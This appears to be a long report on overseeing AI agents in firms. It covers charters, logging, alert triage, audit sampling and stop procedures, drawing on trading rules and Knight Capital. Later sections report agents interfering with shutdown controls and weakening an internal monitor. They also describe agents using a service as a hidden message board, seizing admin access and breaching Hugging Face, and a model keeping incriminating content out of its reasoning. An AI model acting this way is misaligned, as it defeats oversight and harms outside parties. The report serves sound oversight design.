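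activeMind.legal's *Article 26* reproduces a further paragraph that preserves the firm's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the system's provider specifies. The law therefore does not require a separate department. It does require someone who can act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a firm must monitor its high-risk systems. If using one may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. An overseer who can only write to a manager may be too slow.

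The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, has the same wording on competence, training, authority and support.

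A firm first has to decide whether its system is high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug 2026*, an article from the privacy professionals' association, warns that few firms have written down their reasons for this decision. It contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants or route insurance claims. The insurer's help-desk agent is closer to the chatbot, but its claims agent needs a proper legal analysis. The same article says firms point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, but a chart can't show that the person in a post has been trained or can stop the agent. Better evidence would be the training record, the list of people with stop credentials, and the results of a drill in which someone on that list used their credentials.

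The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a separate, voluntary set of commitments for developers of AI models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Developers that sign it agree to assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages these risks, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. They can divide these among the board, executives, operational teams and auditors. The chapter also covers resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. A department's budget can easily omit computing power, which safety staff need to test large models.

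IMDA notes that firms have traditionally assigned responsibility according to fixed workflows, while an agent may take a different route each time. Making someone responsible for each agent and each type of failure is therefore more reliable than making someone responsible for each step. IMDA also wants firms to define responsibilities with outside suppliers as well as among their own staff. The insurer's contract with its model supplier should specify whom to call at night and what that person can switch off. Because the technology changes quickly, IMDA wants firms to be able to update their approach. The charter can list tools and suppliers in an annex that the head of the department can change without a board meeting.

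### The precedent of algorithmic trading

Long before they had AI agents, banks and other investment firms ran software that trades without a person approving each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out how they must organise themselves to control this software, in more detail than any of the AI rules above.

The regulation requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Senior management must designate a person to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. Firms must record the nature and date of every material change, who made it and who approved it. They must also tell traders, compliance and risk management about any change in what their systems do.

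Compliance staff need only a general understanding of the algorithms, but they must be in continuous contact with people who know the algorithms in detail. At all times, they must either have direct access to the "kill functionality", which immediately cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, or be able to reach someone who does. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders when an algorithm disrupts the market or its trades look like market abuse.

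The trader in charge of the algorithm monitors trading as it happens, and so does the risk management function or an independent control function. The staff of that function must not work under the trader and must be able to challenge the trader. The monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

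The regulation lets a firm override an automatic control that has blocked an order, but only temporarily, for that specific trade, and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated individual must authorise it. Another control switches off the trading system after an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

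The insurer could copy much of this. Like the trader, its claims manager knows the work best and has the most to gain from keeping the agent running. It makes sense for the manager to watch the agent, along with someone outside the claims division who has less to gain. The terms for overriding a blocked order would work for a blocked claims payment with almost no changes.

The five-second alert is harder to copy. A trading order has a price, a quantity and a named security, which software can compare with a limit almost instantly. The insurer's payment system can do the same with a payment of £2,000 that should have been £500. But an agent can also misstate the terms of a policy in a letter to a customer, and software can't detect that mistake by comparing a number with a limit. The insurer may learn of it only when the customer complains. The charter should therefore set different alert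 times for different failures, and the department should not treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

Trading firms also get help from outside. They can compare their own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, and exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. The insurer's bank may query an odd payment, but nobody outside the insurer keeps a second record of the agent's decisions to refuse claims.

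A firm can also test a conventional trading algorithm more thoroughly than an agent, because the algorithm follows a strategy fixed by its designer, while an agent may plan new steps for each task. This difference is shrinking as trading firms adopt AI. The regulation does not explicitly mention AI, but Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* reports that supervisors expect firms to consider its influence in their annual self-assessments. That expectation comes from a non-binding briefing by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026). ESMA issued it partly because national supervisors had come to apply the rules differently, including those on governance and testing, even though the rules were detailed and had been in force since 2018.

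### Whether powerful risk managers reduce risk

The trading rules are based on the assumption that firms take fewer bad risks when the people who oversee them have real authority. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested this idea on US banks in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. The study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, but the figures here come from the 2012 version.

The researchers built an index of the risk function's strength from six facts about each bank. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had worked in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than average. The researchers used a statistical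 method to combine the six into one score, so they did not have to decide how much each should count.

The sample was 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk, its exposure to rare but large losses, as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7 per cent.

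Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower the next year. For the average bank, the fall on its worst days would have been 4.1 to 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7. The difference is modest, but useful to a bank if the stronger risk function caused it.

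A cautious bank may choose safer loans and also pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks in the following years, and did not strengthen those functions any faster. Some banks seem to have kept their appetite for risk despite the crisis.

The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays constant, and the link remained. But a bank's attitude can also change, so that it cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer in the same year. To account for this, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after 1998, since a bank's own attitude should not affect what its peers did. The link remained in this test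 too. They concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole pattern, although they still considered the two explanations very difficult to separate.

Even if stronger risk functions did make banks safer, the insurer couldn't tell from the study which feature to copy. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, and tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, neither had a statistically significant link with tail risk. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so the title alone did not distinguish the safer banks in the crisis. The index also doesn't measure whether anyone could stop a trade, and the study's measure of risk is based on share prices, which are very different from an agent's mistakes with claims. The study gives the insurer some reason to make the head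 of the department senior and to have an experienced board committee meet often, but the insurer cannot use it to predict how many wrong payments this would prevent.

### The insurer's charter

The insurer's charter could fit on one page. The posts and time limits below are assumed.

1. The department covers every AI agent that the insurer builds, buys or finds in use.
2. The head of the department reports to the chief risk officer and meets the board's risk committee without other executives four times a year. A deputy has the same powers when the head is away.
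3. The department's staff can read any agent's logs, permissions and settings without asking its owner.
4. No agent goes live or moves to a more autonomous tier without the head's written consent. If the head does not answer within ten working days, the chief risk officer decides.
5. The department's duty officer can suspend any agent without permission. From 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. and at weekends, the shift leader on the security desk is the duty officer, and a second person on each shift is the deputy.
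6. A suspended agent restarts only when its owner and the head of the department both agree. Each owner names a deputy and the staff who will do the agent's work in the meantime.
7. Only the chief executive can overrule the head. If the chief executive is away, the finance director can do so. The decision must include a reason, any extra safeguards and an end date no more than 14 days away. The risk committee receives the decision and the head's objection within two working days.
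8. The board sets the department's budget, and the chief executive cannot cut it during the year or dismiss the head without the risk committee's consent.

The deputies matter because an agent can go wrong while the head is on holiday. The EU trading regulation likewise aims to reduce a firm's dependence on any single person or unit. The insurer chose the finance director to stand in for the chief executive because the claims director, though equally senior, would be ruling on their own division's agent.

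If the chief risk officer regularly decides requests under line 4 because the department is short of staff, owners may learn to submit them in busy weeks and wait for the deadline to pass. The risk committee should therefore see how many requests reached the chief risk officer this way and, if the number rises, give the department more staff or a longer deadline.

Line 6 gives the owner and the head of the department a veto over each other. Suppose the security desk suspends the claims agent late on a Saturday because it has paid several customers twice. On Monday, the head of claims wants to restart it with a lower ceiling, but the head of the department wants to find the cause first. The agent therefore stays off, and claims handlers pay the urgent claims by hand. If the head of claims thinks the delay is doing more harm than the fault, line 7 allows an appeal to the chief executive, who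 must record their name and reason if they decide to restart the agent.

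## Watching agents day to day

The hypothetical insurer's duty officer can suspend an agent without asking anyone, but first has to learn that something is wrong. That depends on what the insurer records, which records trigger an alert, and how soon someone reads the alert. IMDA warns that agents' logs are so long that firms struggle to get useful information from them, especially when trying to spot a dangerous action as it happens.

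### What to record

IMDA advises firms to decide why they are monitoring an agent before they choose what to log, because interrupting an agent mid-task requires different records from finding out afterwards why the task failed. It gives priority to high-risk activities such as financial transactions and database changes. For a small claims payment, the insurer might record the following.

| Field | Example | Use |
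|---|---|---|
| Agent and task | Claims-payment agent, claim 48213, step 7 | Puts the steps of one claim in order |
| Action and result | Pay £180; completed | Shows what happened, including blocked attempts |
| Data touched | Policy record, repair invoice | Shows what the agent could have leaked or misread |
| Approver | None required below £500 | Names the handler if there was one |
| Versions | Model, excess rule, company policy | Identifies the customers affected by a fault |

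The version numbers are easy to leave out. Suppose the coding agent's faulty excess rule goes live on a Thursday and staff find it the next day. If each entry includes the version, they can list the claims that used the faulty rule. Otherwise, they may have to recalculate all 2,000 claims from that week.

IMDA recommends monitoring the exchange between user and agent, the agent's use of tools, and the model's reasoning. If a customer receives the wrong amount, the first shows whether the customer typed the wrong figure, the second shows what the agent sent to the payment system, and the third may show how the agent arrived at the amount. If a task keeps the same number as it passes from one agent to the next, staff can trace a fault back to an earlier agent. IMDA also suggests connecting agents to the monitoring tools a firm already has, using standards such as OpenTelemetry, which traces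 a request through several systems.

The log has to be stored where the agents can't alter it, and IMDA wants firms to keep records of failures that nobody can delete. This should apply to managers too, since an agent's owner may want to remove the records of a bad week before the next review.

### Who reads an alert, and how fast

IMDA's two examples of events that should raise an alert are an attempt at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Ant International, a payments company in IMDA's case studies, has a similar safeguard in the agent workflows its staff build. The software checks the agent's output, notifies the user when the agent retries, and ends the workflow after a set number of failures.

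The response to an alert should match the risk. In IMDA's scheme, low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a more serious one may halt the agent until a person assesses it. The insurer could turn this into a table for its duty officers (the thresholds and times are assumed).

| Event | First reader | Time limit | When it goes higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blocked attempt to open a file unrelated to the task | Department analyst | Next working day | The agent tries again |
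| Twenty identical tool calls in a minute | Duty officer | 30 minutes | The cause is still unclear |
| Customer data sent to an unknown address; software pauses the agent | Duty officer | 15 minutes | At once, to the head of the department |
| Several agents using the same corrupted records | Duty officer | 15 minutes | At once, to the head of the department and every owner |

If the first reader does not respond within five minutes, the two most urgent alerts should go to the deputy on the same shift. The agent's owner should receive a copy of each alert but should not be the only reader.

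OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful default for alerts that are still unclear when the time runs out. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, a duty officer who doesn't understand what an agent is doing has to stop it, and anyone who wants it to continue has to explain why it is safe.

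Some errors, such as a letter that misstates a customer's cover, may never trigger an alert. IMDA advises firms to give users a human contact for complaints about an agent, and the insurer can treat these complaints as monitoring data. For example, three complaints about the same mistake in a week could trigger an alert.

### Rules, statistics and AI readers

A fixed rule compares an event with a limit that someone set in advance. For example, a rule can catch every recorded payment above £500 that lacks an approval. Such rules cost almost nothing to run, and the reason for each alert is clear. They miss anything nobody thought to write down, as well as breaches made up of permitted steps, such as the email to a repair shop that included details of a driver's injuries. Kaptein and colleagues note that filters which scan text for sensitive details have the same weakness.

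Statistical anomaly detection builds a model of an agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can find faults that nobody wrote a rule to catch, but whether it does depends on what it measures. The faulty excess rule, for example, adds an average of £40 to each of 240 small payments a day. If these payments normally average £200 with a standard deviation of £100 (an assumed figure), an extra £40 on one of them is well within the usual variation. The daily average varies much less, with a standard error of £100 ÷ √240, or about £6.50. A rise of £40 is about six times that, so a monitor that tracks the average would flag it on the first day.

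The same monitor would miss a fault that was already present when it learned the normal pattern, or one that grew so slowly that the pattern shifted with it. It also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. A hailstorm could also raise the average payment by £40, even if every claim were correct.

An AI model can read other agents' records and interpret them. It could compare a letter with the customer's policy, or flag an agent that opened a personnel file while checking an invoice. It can also review a session as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause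 the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay, so the test is only a rough comparison. A user who wants the work finished may also dismiss the alert too quickly, so for high-risk work the insurer should have its duty officer decide instead of the user.

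An AI monitor can make mistakes that are hard to predict. If it uses the same model as the claims agent, both may misread the same clause about flood damage. A forged document that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. If the agent's record leaves out the important fact, the monitor cannot detect the problem. People therefore need to check the monitor's alerts before anyone relies on them and read some of the records it passed. IMDA adds that human review helps detect kinds of behaviour that nobody had accounted for.

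Most firms will want all three methods. Rules suit limits that can be written exactly in code, and statistics suit high volumes of similar actions. The AI reader costs the most per record, so it is best kept for letters, plans and long sessions that the other two can't interpret.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose six of the insurer's 12,000 daily actions are breaches, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions (all assumed figures). Each day it would flag about five breaches and 120 harmless actions.

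- Real alerts: 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 a day
- False alarms: 11,994 × 0.01 = about 120 a day
- Share of alerts that are real: 5.4 ÷ 125.4 = about 4 per cent

The monitor wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless actions, but harmless actions are so common that it raises about 22 false alerts for every real one. Someone who reads these alerts is likely to start dismissing them, much as users of coding agents approve prompts without reading them.

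Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since only about 5 per cent of the monitor's alerts would be real even if it caught every breach. If it instead flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, that share would rise to 31 per cent. But a monitor tuned to raise fewer alerts usually also misses more breaches.

The insurer can sort alerts by risk. Suppose 1,200 of the daily actions are higher-risk: the 600 that need approval, the 240 small payments and the 360 letters to customers. If four of the six breaches occur among these actions, the monitor raises about 16 alerts a day on them, of which 23 per cent are real breaches. Someone reads these 16 alerts promptly. The other 110 can wait because they concern actions that staff can undo, but someone still has to deal with them.

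A second check reduces the number of alerts that people must review. A slower and more expensive monitor, such as an AI model that reads the whole session, examines only what the first monitor flagged. This example assumes that the second monitor keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones, and that a person needs ten minutes to review each remaining alert.

| Arrangement | Alerts a person reads each day | Share that are real | Breaches caught, of 6 | Reading time a day |
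|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for everything | 125 | 4% | 5.4 | 21 hours |
| Second check on every alert | 17 | 29% | 4.9 | 3 hours |
| Second check on lower-risk alerts only | 28 | 19% | 5.2 | 5 hours |

The second check saves up to 18 hours a day but dismisses some real breaches. Using it only on lower-risk alerts takes the insurer two more hours, but the software then never dismisses an alert about a payment. These results depend on the two monitors making different mistakes. If both are built on the same model, the second may confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

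### How many people the alerts need

With one monitor, analysts would spend about 146 hours a week reading alerts, including those from weekends, when the agents also work. If each analyst has 30 hours a week for alerts and works 44 weeks a year, the insurer needs six analysts. Adding the second check on lower-risk alerts cuts the reading to 33 hours a week, which takes one or two analysts.

The insurer also needs someone available when an urgent alert arrives. Covering weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. takes 50 hours a week, which requires two people once holidays are included. They can also read all the lower-risk alerts in that time. The security desk covers the rest of the week. If alerts arrive evenly, the desk receives about nine urgent ones on a weeknight, which take an hour and a half to handle. Its staff may not recognise a wrong claims decision, so the rule to pause an agent when in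 doubt matters most at night.

The number of alerts can be well above average on some days. One fault in the claims agent could set off an alert for each of 240 payments, so the software should group alerts with the same cause into a single case. False alarms also rise with the agents' workload. If it doubles, the insurer gets about 240 false alarms a day from the single monitor, even if the number of breaches stays the same.

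The staffing plan is reliable only if its false alarm rate and detection rate are accurate. The insurer can measure false alarms directly, because readers record which alerts were false. The detection rate is harder to measure, since a missed breach triggers no alert. The department can estimate it by planting known breaches, as it does to test human reviewers, or by replaying recorded incidents.

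### Auditing a random sample

Nobody knows in advance that there are six breaches a day. To estimate the number, the insurer has to examine actions that raised no alert, and a random sample is the simplest way to choose them.

If a proportion p of actions are breaches, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a breach rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 300 would contain no breaches only about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. An auditor who finds no breach in 300 actions can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This is the 3/n rule, which also applies to an agent's record of clean decisions.

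A clean sample of 300 actions is weak reassurance for the insurer, because it shows only that the breach rate is probably below about 1 per cent, which would be 120 breaches a day. At the assumed rate of six a day, or one in 2,000, the auditor would find no breaches in 86 per cent of samples that size. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, the auditor needs about 6,000 actions without a breach. At two minutes per action, checking 300 takes ten hours and checking 6,000 takes 200 hours.

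The insurer could spread the larger audit over a quarter, at about three hours each working day. The result would then be an average for the quarter. If the supplier changed the model halfway through, the sample would combine two systems and might be a poor guide to the current one. As with human reviewers, missed errors weaken the result. If auditors recognise only half of the breaches, 6,000 clean records support a limit of one in 1,000.

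Random sampling also misses rare kinds of action. If the help-desk agent handles 20 requests a day for access to customer records, a daily sample of 300 out of 12,000 actions will include one of them every other day on average. The insurer would learn much more by reading all 20, which takes 40 minutes. A fault that lasts ten minutes can go unnoticed for the same reason, even if it does great damage, because a random sample is no more likely to include a serious breach than a trivial one.

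Auditors also have to choose whether to sample single actions or whole tasks. The medical report and the email are in separate records, so an auditor who samples single actions will probably never see them together. Sampling whole tasks solves this, although each takes longer to read. No sample will include actions missing from the log, such as those of an unapproved agent.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

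OpenAI has published more detail than most firms about how it monitors agents working inside the company, though nearly all of it is self-reported. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

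In August, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all other tool use by GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model that followed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that by November monitoring covered every internal deployment that uses tools. It also states that the company's Safety Advisory Group may decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

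OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of detection, followed by a human response. In the first, probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and that investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in.

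Probes that use little computing power can run all the time because only a fraction of the activity reaches the layers that use more. Even so, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. That target excludes the time before detection, so an alert can come more than 30 minutes after the breach itself.

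In September, a model in training reached the live internet when it should not have. Business Today reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI also replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. The agents had not breached Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after they left.

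The September case is the better evidence, because the system worked on an event that nobody had prepared it for. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face attack, so the system's success on that recording is unsurprising. Neither result shows how many incidents the system missed or how many false alarms its staff read.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of Astra, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also says that monitoring based on a model's written reasoning had become less reliable, because Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This could explain some of the fall in flags, although OpenAI's other tests also found Astra less likely to violate restrictions. In October,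 ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had weakened an internal monitoring system, which is another reason to treat results from that monitoring with caution.

The insurer can copy the coverage rule, the layers and the 30-minute default, but probably not the probes, because a firm that rents a model normally has no access to the model's internal activity.

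### Agents bought from a supplier

A firm that buys an agent as a finished product may see even less. When customers use Astra with tools, OpenAI monitors that use through a system like its internal one, so it may learn of a problem before the customer does. The insurer should ask every supplier whether it monitors the agent and whether it will pass on alerts about the insurer's work.

Suppose the insurer replaces its help-desk agent with a purchased one that takes 4,000 actions a day. The insurer's own systems receive and log 2,500 of these as requests, while the other 1,500 take place inside the supplier's platform (assumed figures). The insurer can see that the agent reset a password, but perhaps not which documents it consulted or why it chose that account. If an auditor finds no breach in 300 of the logged actions, the 1 per cent limit applies only to the 2,500 and not to the actions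 inside the supplier's platform, which the audit didn't cover.

The insurer can get part of the record through its contract with the supplier. The supplier could agree to provide a searchable log of each tool call, keep it for a fixed period, and report incidents within hours. A supplier may refuse some of this to protect its product or other customers' data. Even one that agrees may deliver an incomplete log, so the insurer should run a few known tasks and check that each step appears.

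GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited its use of purchased agents until it could better oversee them itself. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, it gave two coding assistants only to its own employees, for systems that were not critical and held less data. It also barred connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. Meanwhile, it began to build central logging and monitoring to support wider use. The case study does not report how many problems this caught, but the sequence is sensible because a firm needs records of what an agent did to investigate it.

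Confining a purchased agent to its supplier's platform, as MSD does by default, limits the damage the agent can do elsewhere in the firm. But the supplier may then control most of the records of the agent's work. If the agent handles sensitive data on that platform, the buyer also needs access to those records.

The insurer can see least when its agents deal with agents that other firms run. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. In the last two, no firm can control the whole system alone. If the claims agent negotiates a repair price with a garage's agent, the insurer can log every message its agent sends and receives, but it can't inspect the instructions behind the garage's replies, and it can suspend only its own agent. It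 should therefore compare each agreed price with its own records of similar repairs, and send unusual ones to a claims handler before paying.

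## Stopping an agent and dealing with a breach

The stop procedure sets out in advance whom to call, what to switch off, and what must happen before the agent runs again, because a duty officer who gets an urgent alert late on a Saturday has little time to work this out. The technical part, often called a kill switch, is only a small part of what the firm has to do.

### The stop procedure, step by step

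Suppose the hypothetical insurer's claims-payment agent starts paying some customers twice. The insurer could respond in ten steps.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | An alert flags two payments on one claim | Monitoring software |
| 2. Decide | Someone reads the alert and orders a stop if its cause is still unclear after 15 minutes | Duty officer |
| 3. Halt | The payment system refuses all requests from the agent and holds payments that have not yet left | Duty officer |
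| 4. Revoke credentials | Staff cancel every login the agent holds | Security desk |
| 5. Find what the agent started | Staff look for scheduled jobs, copies of the agent and tasks it gave to other agents | Security desk |
| 6. Hand over the work | Claims handlers pay urgent claims | Claims manager |
| 7. Preserve records | Staff copy the logs, settings and version numbers | Monitoring department |
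| 8. Notify | The insurer tells customers, its bank, the supplier and any regulator that must know | Head of the department |
| 9. Investigate | Staff find the cause and every affected claim | Department and owner |
| 10. Restart | Two people agree that the conditions for a restart are met | Owner and head of the department |

Steps 4 to 8 can overlap because different people do them. But nobody should repair the agent until the department has copied its records, since a repair can erase the evidence.

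The halt has to work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including some in which agents interfered with shutdown controls. The insurer should block the agent's requests at the payment system instead of telling the agent to stop. The small payments that the system holds overnight should stay on hold until staff have cancelled the duplicates.

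Blocking payments leaves the agent's other logins working, so the security desk has to cancel those as well. It also has to find anything the agent set up that could keep running without it. US banks are now checking this in their reviews of kill switches, according to Hindustan Times. When OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face, its staff shut down six running programs and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by its models. Ending the tests alone would have left those accounts for later agents to find, and agents in a separate test had already used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

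When an agent is stopped, staff have to take over its work. The insurer's agent pays 240 small claims a day. At ten minutes each, those claims would take handlers 40 hours, which is a day's work for five people. If the claims manager can spare only two, they can pay 96 claims and the other 144 wait. The manager should decide beforehand which customers come first, such as those who cannot live in their homes. A simple program with fixed rules could pay some of the rest, such as claims for windscreen repairs at an agreed price.

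### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

The insurer's charter rightly lets the duty officer suspend any agent without a second signature. The agent's owner should have the same power, because the owner may notice a fault before the department does.

Suppose a needless one-hour stop costs the insurer £400 in handlers' time (an assumed figure). A faulty agent capped at 40 payments an hour of up to £500 each could lose £20,000 in that hour, so stopping it is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 2 per cent (£400 ÷ £20,000). In the monitoring example, 23 per cent of the alerts on higher-risk actions were real. But most faults would cost less than £20,000 an hour. If a typical fault costs £1,000 an hour, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance is above 40 per cent, so the officer should look at the alert first. The officer has 15 minutes to do that, and the agent is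 stopped if it is still unclear by then whether the fault is real.

The officer may also be asleep or busy. OpenAI says it is working on software that will end a test if paged staff do not respond within a short period. The insurer could have similar software stop the claims agent at night, when fewer people are around to notice an unanswered alert.

Restarting an agent should require approval from more people than stopping it, because a restart is much less urgent. Staff can test a repair while handlers pay the urgent claims, and waiting another day rarely does severe harm. The agent's owner usually wants it back most and, with a backlog to clear, may accept a weak explanation of the fault. A second person with no backlog is more likely to ask whether the fault could happen again.

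### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost control of SMARS, a conventional program that followed fixed rules to send buy and sell orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the program's eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders after Knight had filled its customers' requests.

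From about 8.01 that morning, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9.30, and over about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It eventually lost over $460 million on the unwanted positions it had built up.

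Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were accumulating, but had not connected it to any software that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, although one of the firm's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies.

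Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to make the same error. If they had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $50 million, and they could then have looked for the cause without adding to the damage.

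The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event either by having a second person check the installation or by having a procedure that included the emails in its monitoring. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. An AI agent can fail in less predictable ways than SMARS, so it is even less sensible to diagnose the fault while the agent is still running.

### Detection, decision and execution

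The time it takes to stop an agent has three parts:

time to stop = detection + decision + execution

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until someone receives a usable alert. Decision lasts until a person with the authority orders a stop, and execution lasts until the agent can no longer act. Knight received emails 89 minutes before the market opened that could have served as a warning, so it could have fixed the fault before losing any money. But nobody acted on the emails or had instructions for deciding whether to order a stop.

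The insurer can calculate what each part costs. Its claims agent can pay out at most £20,000 an hour, or about £333 a minute. The times in this example are assumed.

| Part | Without a procedure | Largest loss | With a procedure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | £10,000 | 30 minutes | £10,000 |
| Decision | 2 hours, to find a director | £40,000 | 15 minutes, by the duty officer | £5,000 |
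| Execution | 30 minutes, to find the right engineer | £10,000 | 1 minute | £333 |
| Total | 3 hours | £60,000 | 46 minutes | £15,333 |

Most of the saving comes from letting the duty officer decide. After that change, the time taken to detect the breach accounts for almost two-thirds of the remaining loss, and a faster switch would save very little. An alert after 10 minutes instead of 30 would save up to £6,667.

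When nobody notices a fault for hours, as with the faulty excess rule, the speed of the switch hardly matters, and the overnight hold on small payments protects the insurer better.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and looked for the test answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. On 26 August, it published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The following sequence is drawn from both.

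| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop |
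| 5 July | Responders to an outage of the same service found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 July | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
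| 19 and 20 July | A security tool detected unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, linked the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly traced the activity to a test but decided to let it continue. Scanning a network may not have looked alarming during a test of hacking skills, but agents that were supposed to work separately were also exchanging messages, which was a good reason to stop the test until someone understood why.

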